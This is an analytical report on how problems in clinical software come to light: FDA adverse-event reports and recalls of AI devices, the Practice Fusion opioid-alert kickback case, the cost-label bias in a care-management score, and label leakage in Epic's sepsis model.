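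Many adverse-event reports lack the detail needed to tell whether the AI might have played a part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and classified 108 (25%) as possibly involving the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to classify.

Another group of researchers started with the 691 devices on the FDA's list of AI devices up to July 2023 and looked up their adverse-event reports in November 2024. Only 36 of the devices had any, with 489 events between them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The true number is probably higher, because the group matched devices to reports by authorisation number, and the Australian researchers had found that few reports were linked to one. But missing links are unlikely to account for all 655 devices without a report.

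Cohen et al. (2025) assessed the reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the existing system is not enough to judge whether such devices are safe and effective. Manufacturers' reports can still help find broken equipment, which is mostly what the Australian study found in them.

### What leads to a recall

The FDA can order a recall, but it rarely has to because manufacturers usually start one themselves. Legally, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. The agency sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to patients.

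The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by a delay or loss of function. Most of the recalled devices had never been in a clinical trial, according to the study's lead author, Tinglong Dai.

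About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which the study suggests may be because the 510(k) process misses early failures. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how quickly problems emerge, because many of the devices were too new when the study ended to have had a late recall. The study also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, some of which may have fixed similar faults.

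Publicly traded companies were responsible for more than 90% of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may push them to launch products too early. But large companies may have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints, so some of the difference may reflect better detection.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Software design caused 42% of the recalls, and companies were still investigating another 23%. Software problems of all kinds accounted for 46% of the AI recalls but only 9% of recalls of other 510(k) devices.

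The "software design" recalls in the 691-device study seem to involve ordinary faults rather than badly chosen labels. One program opened another patient's images when a doctor tried to compare scans. Others displayed images the wrong way round, recorded the same blood sugar reading twice or delivered radiation to the wrong place. The manufacturer can demonstrate such a fault by comparing the output with what the program should have done.

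One recall in that study was for low sensitivity. The device missed too many cases and delayed diagnosis and treatment. So a recall can correct poor performance as well as a software bug. But to find the problem, someone had to compare the device's results with the correct diagnoses, not just with a poor training label.

In the same data, companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse-event reports (39%) but only 26 of the 655 without any (4%). Reports may help bring about recalls, but the difference could also arise because companies that look for problems report and recall more, or because complicated devices break more often.

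### Why do so many devices have no reports?

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health searched for adverse-event reports and recalls involving stand-alone AI software and found none for ten product types, which cover 244 authorised devices. It describes them all as radiology devices, but its table includes 18 for endoscopy and two for pathology, so 224 are for radiology. These include programs that look for cancers and broken bones, and programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

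Hardian Health considers three explanations. The first is that nobody uses the devices, which the consultancy thinks is unlikely because American radiologists have reportedly adopted AI quickly. It has no usage figures for individual products, though, and some of the 244 may have few customers. Low use could explain the lack of reports for some devices, but probably not for whole categories.

It is also hard to believe that the devices never make mistakes. A program that is right 95% of the time is wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 scans. Radiologists readily say they have seen AI make errors.

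That leaves underreporting, which Hardian Health considers the real explanation. Few users know how to file a report, and the MedWatch website is awkward to use. The companies that do report seem to be the ones that look for problems. The manufacturer of RayStation, radiotherapy planning software, filed more than 90 reports about small issues. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans, reviews its own results and reports possible missed cases. These companies may have filed so many reports more because they are diligent than because their products are dangerous.

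The legal definitions probably contribute as well. Suppose a manufacturer states that its program finds 90% of a certain type of tumour. When the program misses one, the manufacturer can argue that it performed as labelled and that the radiologist was responsible for reading the scan anyway. Hardian Health thinks a missed cancer should be reportable because the patient could be seriously harmed. But if manufacturers treat misses as normal performance, thousands of errors could go unreported without anyone concealing them.

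This matters for proposals to rely more on monitoring after sale. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers skip 510(k) review for some radiology AI if they kept up monitoring, training and transparency. According to the FDA, the petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease and software that sorts scans by urgency. Those categories overlap with the ones where Hardian Health found no reports. The FDA refused the petition in September 2026 because the company had not shown that review before sale was unnecessary (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, a Taiwanese news article).

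### A case where reports accumulated

Reports do sometimes accumulate, as they did for the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker at the time, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, there were seven malfunction reports and one injury report in the device's roughly three years on the market without AI. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

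These reports are unconfirmed and don't prove that the AI was to blame. The second period was longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. More surgeons may have been using the system, and one well-known injury can prompt people to report others. A proper comparison would need the number of operations in each period.

Still, several things made a problem with this device easy to notice. If a navigation system shows an instrument in the wrong place, the surgeon may discover the error within minutes, from the anatomy or from an injury. The system is easy to suspect because it is in use when the error is discovered. An injury during sinus surgery can be severe enough to be reportable. The reports also named one product, and the company had announced when it changed the software, so journalists could count the reports before and after that date.

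### Where a systematic tilt drops out

The FDA can learn from a harm only if somebody notices it and connects it with the software. The hospital or manufacturer must then consider it reportable and describe it in enough detail to show what went wrong, and someone must pool the report with similar ones.

In the earlier example of two acceptable drugs, a tool's tilt towards drug A led to 20 extra complications among 10,000 patients. Doctors would notice many of them, so the first condition is largely met. The second is not, because each doctor chose a suitable drug and a known side effect followed. A doctor who reported it would probably name drug A. AEMS is designed to hold reports on drugs and devices together, but that would not help if the doctor never mentioned the tool.

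Suppose one doctor did suspect the tool. Of the 6,000 patients on drug A, about 420 (7%) would have the complication, but only 20 of those cases would be due to the tilt, so the chance that the tool caused any particular case is a little under 5%. A cautious company might report the case anyway, while another could reasonably answer that the drug was appropriate and the software worked as intended.

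Describing the problem would be difficult too, because no single patient's record shows how often the tool suggests drug A. Pooled reports would be hard to interpret because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. Without knowing how many patients each tool had been used for and how many complications to expect, an analyst could not tell that there were 20 too many. Even with those figures, an excess that small could be due to chance.

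A rough calculation shows how much it matters that doctors rarely connect a complication with the software. Suppose one doctor in 100 makes that connection, and three other steps each succeed half the time: the harm is noticed, considered reportable and adequately described. If these steps are independent, the 20 extra complications would produce 20 × 1/100 × 1/8 = 0.025 usable reports on average, or one report for every 40 tools with the same tilt. Even if the other three steps always succeeded, the average would rise only to 0.2. Shorter deadlines and better forms would therefore add few reports of this type of harm.

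The anonymous critic of the insulin program did make the link, by comparing the program's effect on patients with results at other hospitals, which no reporting duty requires.

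## How did an alert designed to sell opioids stay in use for nearly three years?

Practice Fusion's pain alert ran in American doctors' offices from 6 July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Nobody was monitoring it as a medical device. Most of what we know about it comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal to avoid prosecution.

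### A sales plan inside a health record

Practice Fusion gave doctors its record software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid for alerts. Paid alerts were legal as long as they followed accepted medical guidelines, according to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. In 2013 the company began talking to Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which appears in the court papers as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue's most important products were extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours and carry a label warning of a greater risk of overdose and death than with immediate-release versions.

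Early on, the two companies discussed using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. This might have helped patients, but the companies dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could "influence provider behavior". Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but also less profitable for Purdue.

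A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, about six to eight times the alert's cost. He told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and explain them to Purdue in person.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The companies promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. Yet a summary of the first design call defined success as "increased prescriptions" for Purdue's drugs, followed by the word "APPROPRIATELY". In May an employee noted that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift" (more prescriptions) as the main objective.

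An auditor who read only the contract would have seen what looked like a legitimate quality-improvement project. Practice Fusion had included a research study in its proposal, partly to make the deal look medical rather than promotional.

### Three alerts and a menu

The tool had three alerts. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire, the Brief Pain Inventory, for patients who had a diagnosis of chronic pain or at least two scores of 4 or more in the past three months. The third prompted clinicians to write a follow-up plan for patients who had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or who had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

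The clinician filled in the plan by choosing from a drop-down menu of nine entries in alphabetical order. They included biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, referral to a pain specialist and surgery. The sixth was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)", and none of the nine named a Purdue product.

Purdue's marketers had asked for the reference to extended-release drugs. In January 2016 the company's director of eMarketing proposed a box that clinicians could tick when they started a patient on one of these drugs, expecting it to prompt them to reconsider the treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the change. The companies took other entries in the list from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, then added opioids. They left out the article's advice on preventing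 misuse, such as screening patients for substance-use disorders.

*Dark Patterns, Electronic Medical Records, and the Opioid Epidemic* (2021) describes the alert as a "dark pattern", an interface that exploits cognitive biases to steer users towards decisions that suit a third party. The alert steered doctors mildly, by repeatedly drawing their attention to pain and then listing a dangerous treatment as equal to safer ones.

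The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in mid-March 2016, almost four months before the alert launched. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but did not adopt its recommendations. The alert also did not follow the quality measure attached to the contract or the label of Purdue's leading drug.

| Standard | What it called for | What the alert did |
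|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline | Prefer non-drug and non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal footing with them |
| CDC guideline | Start opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs | Offered both types in one entry, even for patients who had never taken opioids |
| CDC guideline | Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them after two pain scores of 4 out of 10 |
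| Quality measure 131 | Record a follow-up plan whenever a pain assessment is positive | Asked for a plan only for chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more |
| Drug label | Use only if pain needs daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment and the alternatives are inadequate | Did not check how severe the pain was or whether alternatives had failed |

Finding these departures required no patient data. The tool was a set of simple rules, so a pain specialist could probably have found most of the departures in an afternoon by comparing the trigger rules and the menu with the guideline.

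Doctors saw only one menu at a time, for a patient in pain, with opioids as one of nine options. The doctor made the final choice, and an opioid was reasonable for some of those patients. The alert therefore came close to a systematic tilt toward opioids, although its design was contrary to accepted practice, so a careful review would have rejected it.

### What both companies knew by December 2016

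Practice Fusion had data on both the alerts and the prescriptions, so it could measure the alerts' effect on its own users. It presented the results at Purdue's headquarters on 14 December 2016. By the end of November, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. The presenters reported "a general shift toward EROs from IROs", meaning toward extended-release opioids from immediate-release ones. The shift was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine.

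They had also compared patients' pain scores across five groups of drugs. Only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share of the five. Among patients with chronic pain, these drugs ranked second to last.

That comparison can't establish that extended-release opioids worked worse, because patients who receive them probably have more stubborn pain to begin with, and the gaps were small. In the presentation's counts for chronic pain, about 40% of patients improved on adjuvant drugs (a group that includes antispasmodics), 41% on anti-inflammatory drugs and 42% on immediate-release opioids. Still, a team that wanted to know whether the alert was helping patients would have had good reason to look further.

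One person at the meeting, a Purdue lawyer, pointed out that Purdue had not given the program a proper legal review, and she considered pausing it. Purdue asked Practice Fusion for documents, but the ones it sent did not explain the commercial aim. The alert kept running for more than two years.

The people with the data had seen the shift in prescribing within five months of the launch. They could see it without advanced statistics because they had many doctors' prescriptions in one place and chose to look. But they were looking for evidence of success, so they took the shift as good news. If a rule had required Practice Fusion to monitor its own alert, the company would have produced much the same charts for much the same audience, unless it also had to show them to someone outside.

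### Why the doctors didn't notice

Li and Zhou (2025) independently estimated the alert's effect in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They compared Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2021 by 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with those by physicians in the same specialties and areas who used other systems.

| Average long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
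|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion adopters | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison group | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Before the alert, the Practice Fusion physicians prescribed fewer long-acting opioids (the category that includes Purdue's drugs) than the other physicians. They prescribed almost as many while the alert was running, and more afterwards. After Li and Zhou adjusted for patients' characteristics and local trends, the alert was associated with 5.9% more claims in 2016–2018.

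That is about 0.8 extra claims per physician a year, or one every 15 months. No doctor would notice this in her own practice. A typical user who checked her records would have seen her opioid prescribing fall, because it was falling almost everywhere as regulators and the public became more alarmed. The alert slowed that fall, but this shows up only in a comparison with doctors who didn't have it.

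The estimate has weaknesses. Li and Zhou knew which physicians had adopted the software but not which of them saw the alerts, and they had only three earlier years for comparison. Their result is statistically significant at the usual level only if any unrelated divergence between the groups after the alert began was no more than about three-quarters of the largest divergence before it. However, claims for short-acting opioids did not rise significantly, as we would expect if the alert, rather than a general preference for opioids, was responsible.

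The gap remained after the alert was gone. In 2019–2021, the Practice Fusion physicians made 11.6% more long-acting opioid claims than expected. Li and Zhou think the alert had changed their habits. The gap also appeared among physicians who had moved to a new city and so had mostly new patients, which counts against the explanation that it came from returning patients with an addiction. If Li and Zhou are right, slow detection can cause harm that continues after the tool is switched off, because doctors keep the habits they learned from it.

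Outsiders could have learned that an opioid maker was involved in a pain alert, though not that its marketers had helped to write it or what the companies had measured. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* reports that researchers from Practice Fusion and Purdue announced in 2017 that they were studying a tool with features identical to the alert's, which they had tested on roughly 13 million patients. One of Purdue's researchers presented the study at a conference. The newspaper also spoke to a dermatologist who had used the software for five years and could not remember seeing the alert. She may have had few patients who triggered it, or she may have clicked past it, as busy doctors do with many pop-ups.

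### How prosecutors reached the alert

The investigation began with a death unrelated to Purdue or Practice Fusion. According to Seven Days, Annette Monachelli, a 47-year-old innkeeper in Stowe, Vermont, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after months of headaches. After her husband sued her doctor, the clinic's electronic records showed that the doctor had ordered a brain scan that was never done.

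The clinic had federal liability protection, so a government lawyer, Owen Foster, defended it. He came to suspect that the clinic's record software, made by eClinicalWorks, had failed to pass on the order. His office's inquiry into eClinicalWorks ended in a $155 million civil settlement in May 2017, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. By then the investigators knew how record systems worked and how vendors might cheat, and they looked for similar problems elsewhere.

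Prosecutors in Vermont sent Practice Fusion a civil demand for documents in March 2017, according to *Allscripts’ Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company later received further demands and, in March 2019, a grand jury subpoena. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the case as an investigation into the software's federal certification. It is unclear when investigators first learned of the pain alert, but the US Attorney, Christina Nolan, said her own team uncovered the scheme.

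The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling, and did not disclose the deal even after prosecutors had asked for documents about Purdue. In November 2018, prosecutors told the company in writing that they did not consider it cooperative, and they soon began pursuing part of the case covertly. Practice Fusion removed the alert, along with every other alert that a drug company had paid for, only after prosecutors announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

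Neither the court papers nor the press accounts credit a doctor's complaint or an adverse-event report with helping to expose the alert. The FDA appears in the agreed facts only as the agency that approved the drug's label. The certification process missed the alert, but suspicion that vendors had cheated on certification led prosecutors to companies like this one. Foster's team acknowledged that the scheme might never have come to light without Monachelli's death.

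The legal case also rested on the payment rather than on the alert's effect on patients. Practice Fusion faced two criminal charges, one for taking a kickback and one for conspiring to do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the alert had changed any prescriptions. If the same menu had come about by accident, the anti-kickback law would not have applied, and it is unclear who would have had grounds to investigate.

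The records were also at some risk. Steven Mack, a former sales executive and one of Purdue's main contacts at Practice Fusion, admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. He was sentenced to probation, a $20,000 fine and community service, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

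### The settlement and what it left open

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: $118.6 million to settle civil claims, $25.4 million as a criminal fine, and $959,700 in forfeiture, the amount Purdue had agreed to pay under the contract. The company also had to publish the documents behind the case, and it put more than 400 of them online.

The company admitted that it sought and took the money, that the purpose was to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and that the alert did not follow the guidelines. It also admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than those who did not. That difference alone is weak evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, because two of the three appeared only for patients with a record of pain, and doctors would be more likely to prescribe opioids to those patients anyway.

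Practice Fusion did not admit that the alert had caused "tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions. Under its agreement with prosecutors, it would have to concede this only if it broke the terms and failed to fix the breach. The figure is still plausible, because Li and Zhou's estimate implies about 13,000 extra claims over three years (0.8 × 5,401 × 3). That estimate covers only Medicare patients, and far fewer doctors than the 97,000 providers the alerts had reached by November 2016.

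The civil claims covered more than opioids. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that Practice Fusion made 14 deals for sponsored alerts between 2013 and 2017, including the one with Purdue. Drug companies allegedly helped to choose the guidelines, set the triggers and sometimes wrote the text, and in at least one case Practice Fusion's own lawyers had noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard". The company also allegedly obtained certification by misrepresenting what its software could do, for example in exporting patients' data. Practice Fusion admitted no liability beyond the opioid deal, and no court has ruled on the other claims. Whether the other 13 deals harmed patients is unknown.

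Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, including one for conspiring with Practice Fusion. It admitted paying Practice Fusion between April and December 2016 to recommend OxyContin and two other extended-release opioids, Butrans and Hysingla.

The settlement required an independent body to review and approve each sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. This was the part of the settlement most relevant to detection, and it would probably have stopped the pain alert, since the reviewers could have compared it with the CDC's guideline.

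The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022) describes a dispute that soon arose over the arrangement. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the reviewers adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of their expenses unpaid, and failed to replace them after they resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an 11-week extension.

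The requirement also applied only to alerts that somebody had paid for. If Practice Fusion's staff had copied the same menu in good faith from an outdated textbook, the settlement would not have required anyone independent to review it.

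## How did researchers find models that predicted the wrong thing?

University researchers found the two best-known cases of a model that learned the wrong goal by comparing the models' scores with patients' records, after the models had been in use for years. Nobody had committed a crime in either case, whereas prosecutors could pursue Practice Fusion because a drug company had paid for its alert.

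### A care-management score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. They assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which lets developers predict need instead of benefit, which is harder to predict. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

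Outsiders can rarely study such a tool properly because companies usually keep the training data and methods secret. They may be able to show that it treats two groups differently, but they can only guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 through a large academic hospital. They also had the insurance claims that the tool used as inputs, and they knew it was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. They could link the scores to what happened next, including diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and the actual cost of care.

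The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone would imply a 30% difference in death rates.

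When the researchers compared costs instead of illness, the difference nearly disappeared. At the median score, a year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A company that checked the tool against its own label, cost, would have concluded that it was fair.

Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are. Less of the money went to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, competing demands from work or children, discrimination by clinicians, and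 distrust of the health system.

To show the scale of the problem, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. Starting at the 97th percentile, they replaced the White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is the study's most quoted result, but it is a poor forecast of what a better model would do. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year in question, whereas a real model would have to predict them. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so it never added a very sick White patient whom the score had missed.

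Doctors had a chance to correct the scores. When a patient scored at or above the 55th percentile, the software gave the patient's doctor some background and asked the doctor to consider the programme. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. So the doctors made little difference, although they knew the patients and could see their records. Like the doctors who saw Practice Fusion's alert, they considered patients one at a time.

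### What changed with the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left out race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
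|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the differences were modest, and a developer could have defended any of the three labels. Yet the choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get extra help, to 26.7%. That figure is a more realistic guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%.

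The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

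The score had been in use since at least 2013, and the study appeared in October 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues don't credit a regulator, a complaint or an adverse-event report with prompting their work. They had no contract with the manufacturer and had signed no confidentiality agreement, so the company could not have stopped them from publishing. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten widely used risk scores in 2016, including this one, but its evaluation could not have found the problem because it judged accuracy by how well the scores predicted costs.

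These results describe one product as it worked in the mid-2010s. In 2019 the researchers were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped to include a better label in a later version. It is unclear how many health systems received a version with the better label. Other tools that use cost as a measure of health may well have the same fault.

### Epic's sepsis model and two definitions of sepsis

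In the second case, people disagreed about the right label. Epic trained its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 using a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

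Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. When the researchers counted only scores from before sepsis began, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

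At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Clinicians had already caught most of the cases the model did find. The cases that the model flagged and clinicians had missed, which are the ones an early warning is meant to help with, made up just 7% of all sepsis cases.

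Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals and departments differ in how they bill, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, which are based on signs such as failing organs.

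Suppose two patients develop sepsis from the same infection. One patient's doctor recognises the sepsis and treats it, and the hospital bills for sepsis. The other patient's doctor mistakes it for ordinary pneumonia, and the hospital bills for pneumonia. If billing codes are the labels, the second patient counts as someone without sepsis, so training pushes the model to give low scores to patients like her, even though she needed an alert more than the first patient did.

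Singh said the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis, and he did not accuse Epic of calculation errors. A study at another institution supports him. Like Epic, it identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and it found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But the patients were also different, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards could use a higher one to get fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It could not have improved the AUROC, because that figure already takes every threshold into account. Epic called the configuration "hypothetical", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model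 is lacking in predictive power*. In fact, the hospital was using that threshold, 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Epic also objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The weights in this version were fixed, so tuning presumably meant choosing a threshold and deciding who receives the alerts.

The company had a stronger answer on secrecy, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. If so, staff at any of those hospitals could have noticed that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. But they would have needed to test the model on patients to learn how much harm that input did.

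*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the Epic sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

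### Testing the model before doctors act

A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the model relies on clinicians' own orders. It tested whether the model was useful before a doctor suspected sepsis. The researchers analysed 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They looked for four signs that a clinician might suspect sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

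This creates a problem for the usual way of testing a sepsis model. Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 10:20 the model's score jumps. At 11:00 the patient's blood pressure falls and she meets the criteria for sepsis. The test counts this as a prediction made 40 minutes early, but the score gave the doctor no new information because it was based on the doctor's own orders.

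Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. Doctors order antibiotics for most patients who turn out to have sepsis and for far fewer of the others, so an antibiotic order is a strong clue, and training gives it a large weight. The training process doesn't account for the clue arriving too late to be useful. The label made this model's problem worse, because Epic had dated the start of sepsis by the same kind of order.

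Kamran and colleagues therefore evaluated the model three times, each time with a different cutoff. For each hospitalisation, they used the model's highest score up to that cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

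The most important result is the AUROC of 0.47 in the last row, which is slightly worse than chance. About 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients in the study, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. The 53% in the university's announcement comes from a less strict test, which left out only the scores recorded after a blood culture order.

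Besides learned suspicion, the fall could also reflect the smaller amount of data available earlier in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when she met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

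By that rough comparison, more than half of the fall would have happened even to a model without access to the orders. The rest probably reflects the Epic model's reliance on them. The method may also have lowered both AUROCs somewhat, because patients who never developed sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while those who did often had only hours. The Epic model still gave poor early warning at that hospital, where the simple alternative was also hardly better than chance, but the shortcut caused less of the problem than 0.47 suggests.

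Consistent with this finding, an earlier study cited by Kamran and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. Another study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. However, that study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even without better treatment.

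The first independent test appeared about three years after Epic released the model, and the study of timing almost three years later. Both teams worked at a hospital already using the model, so they had its stored scores, the exact times of doctors' orders, and the patients' outcomes. Hundreds of other hospitals probably held similar data. The Michigan papers do not credit a regulator or an incident report with revealing the problem. Staff were unlikely to report a missed case anyway, because they do not expect software to catch every one. Singh said the results showed a need for more regulatory oversight.

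### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model. The label is now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that many researchers use, and each health system retrains the model on its own patients. Recent studies suggest that the new version is much better.

The largest of these studies, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. The updated model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. They also ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the updated model did better at every site.

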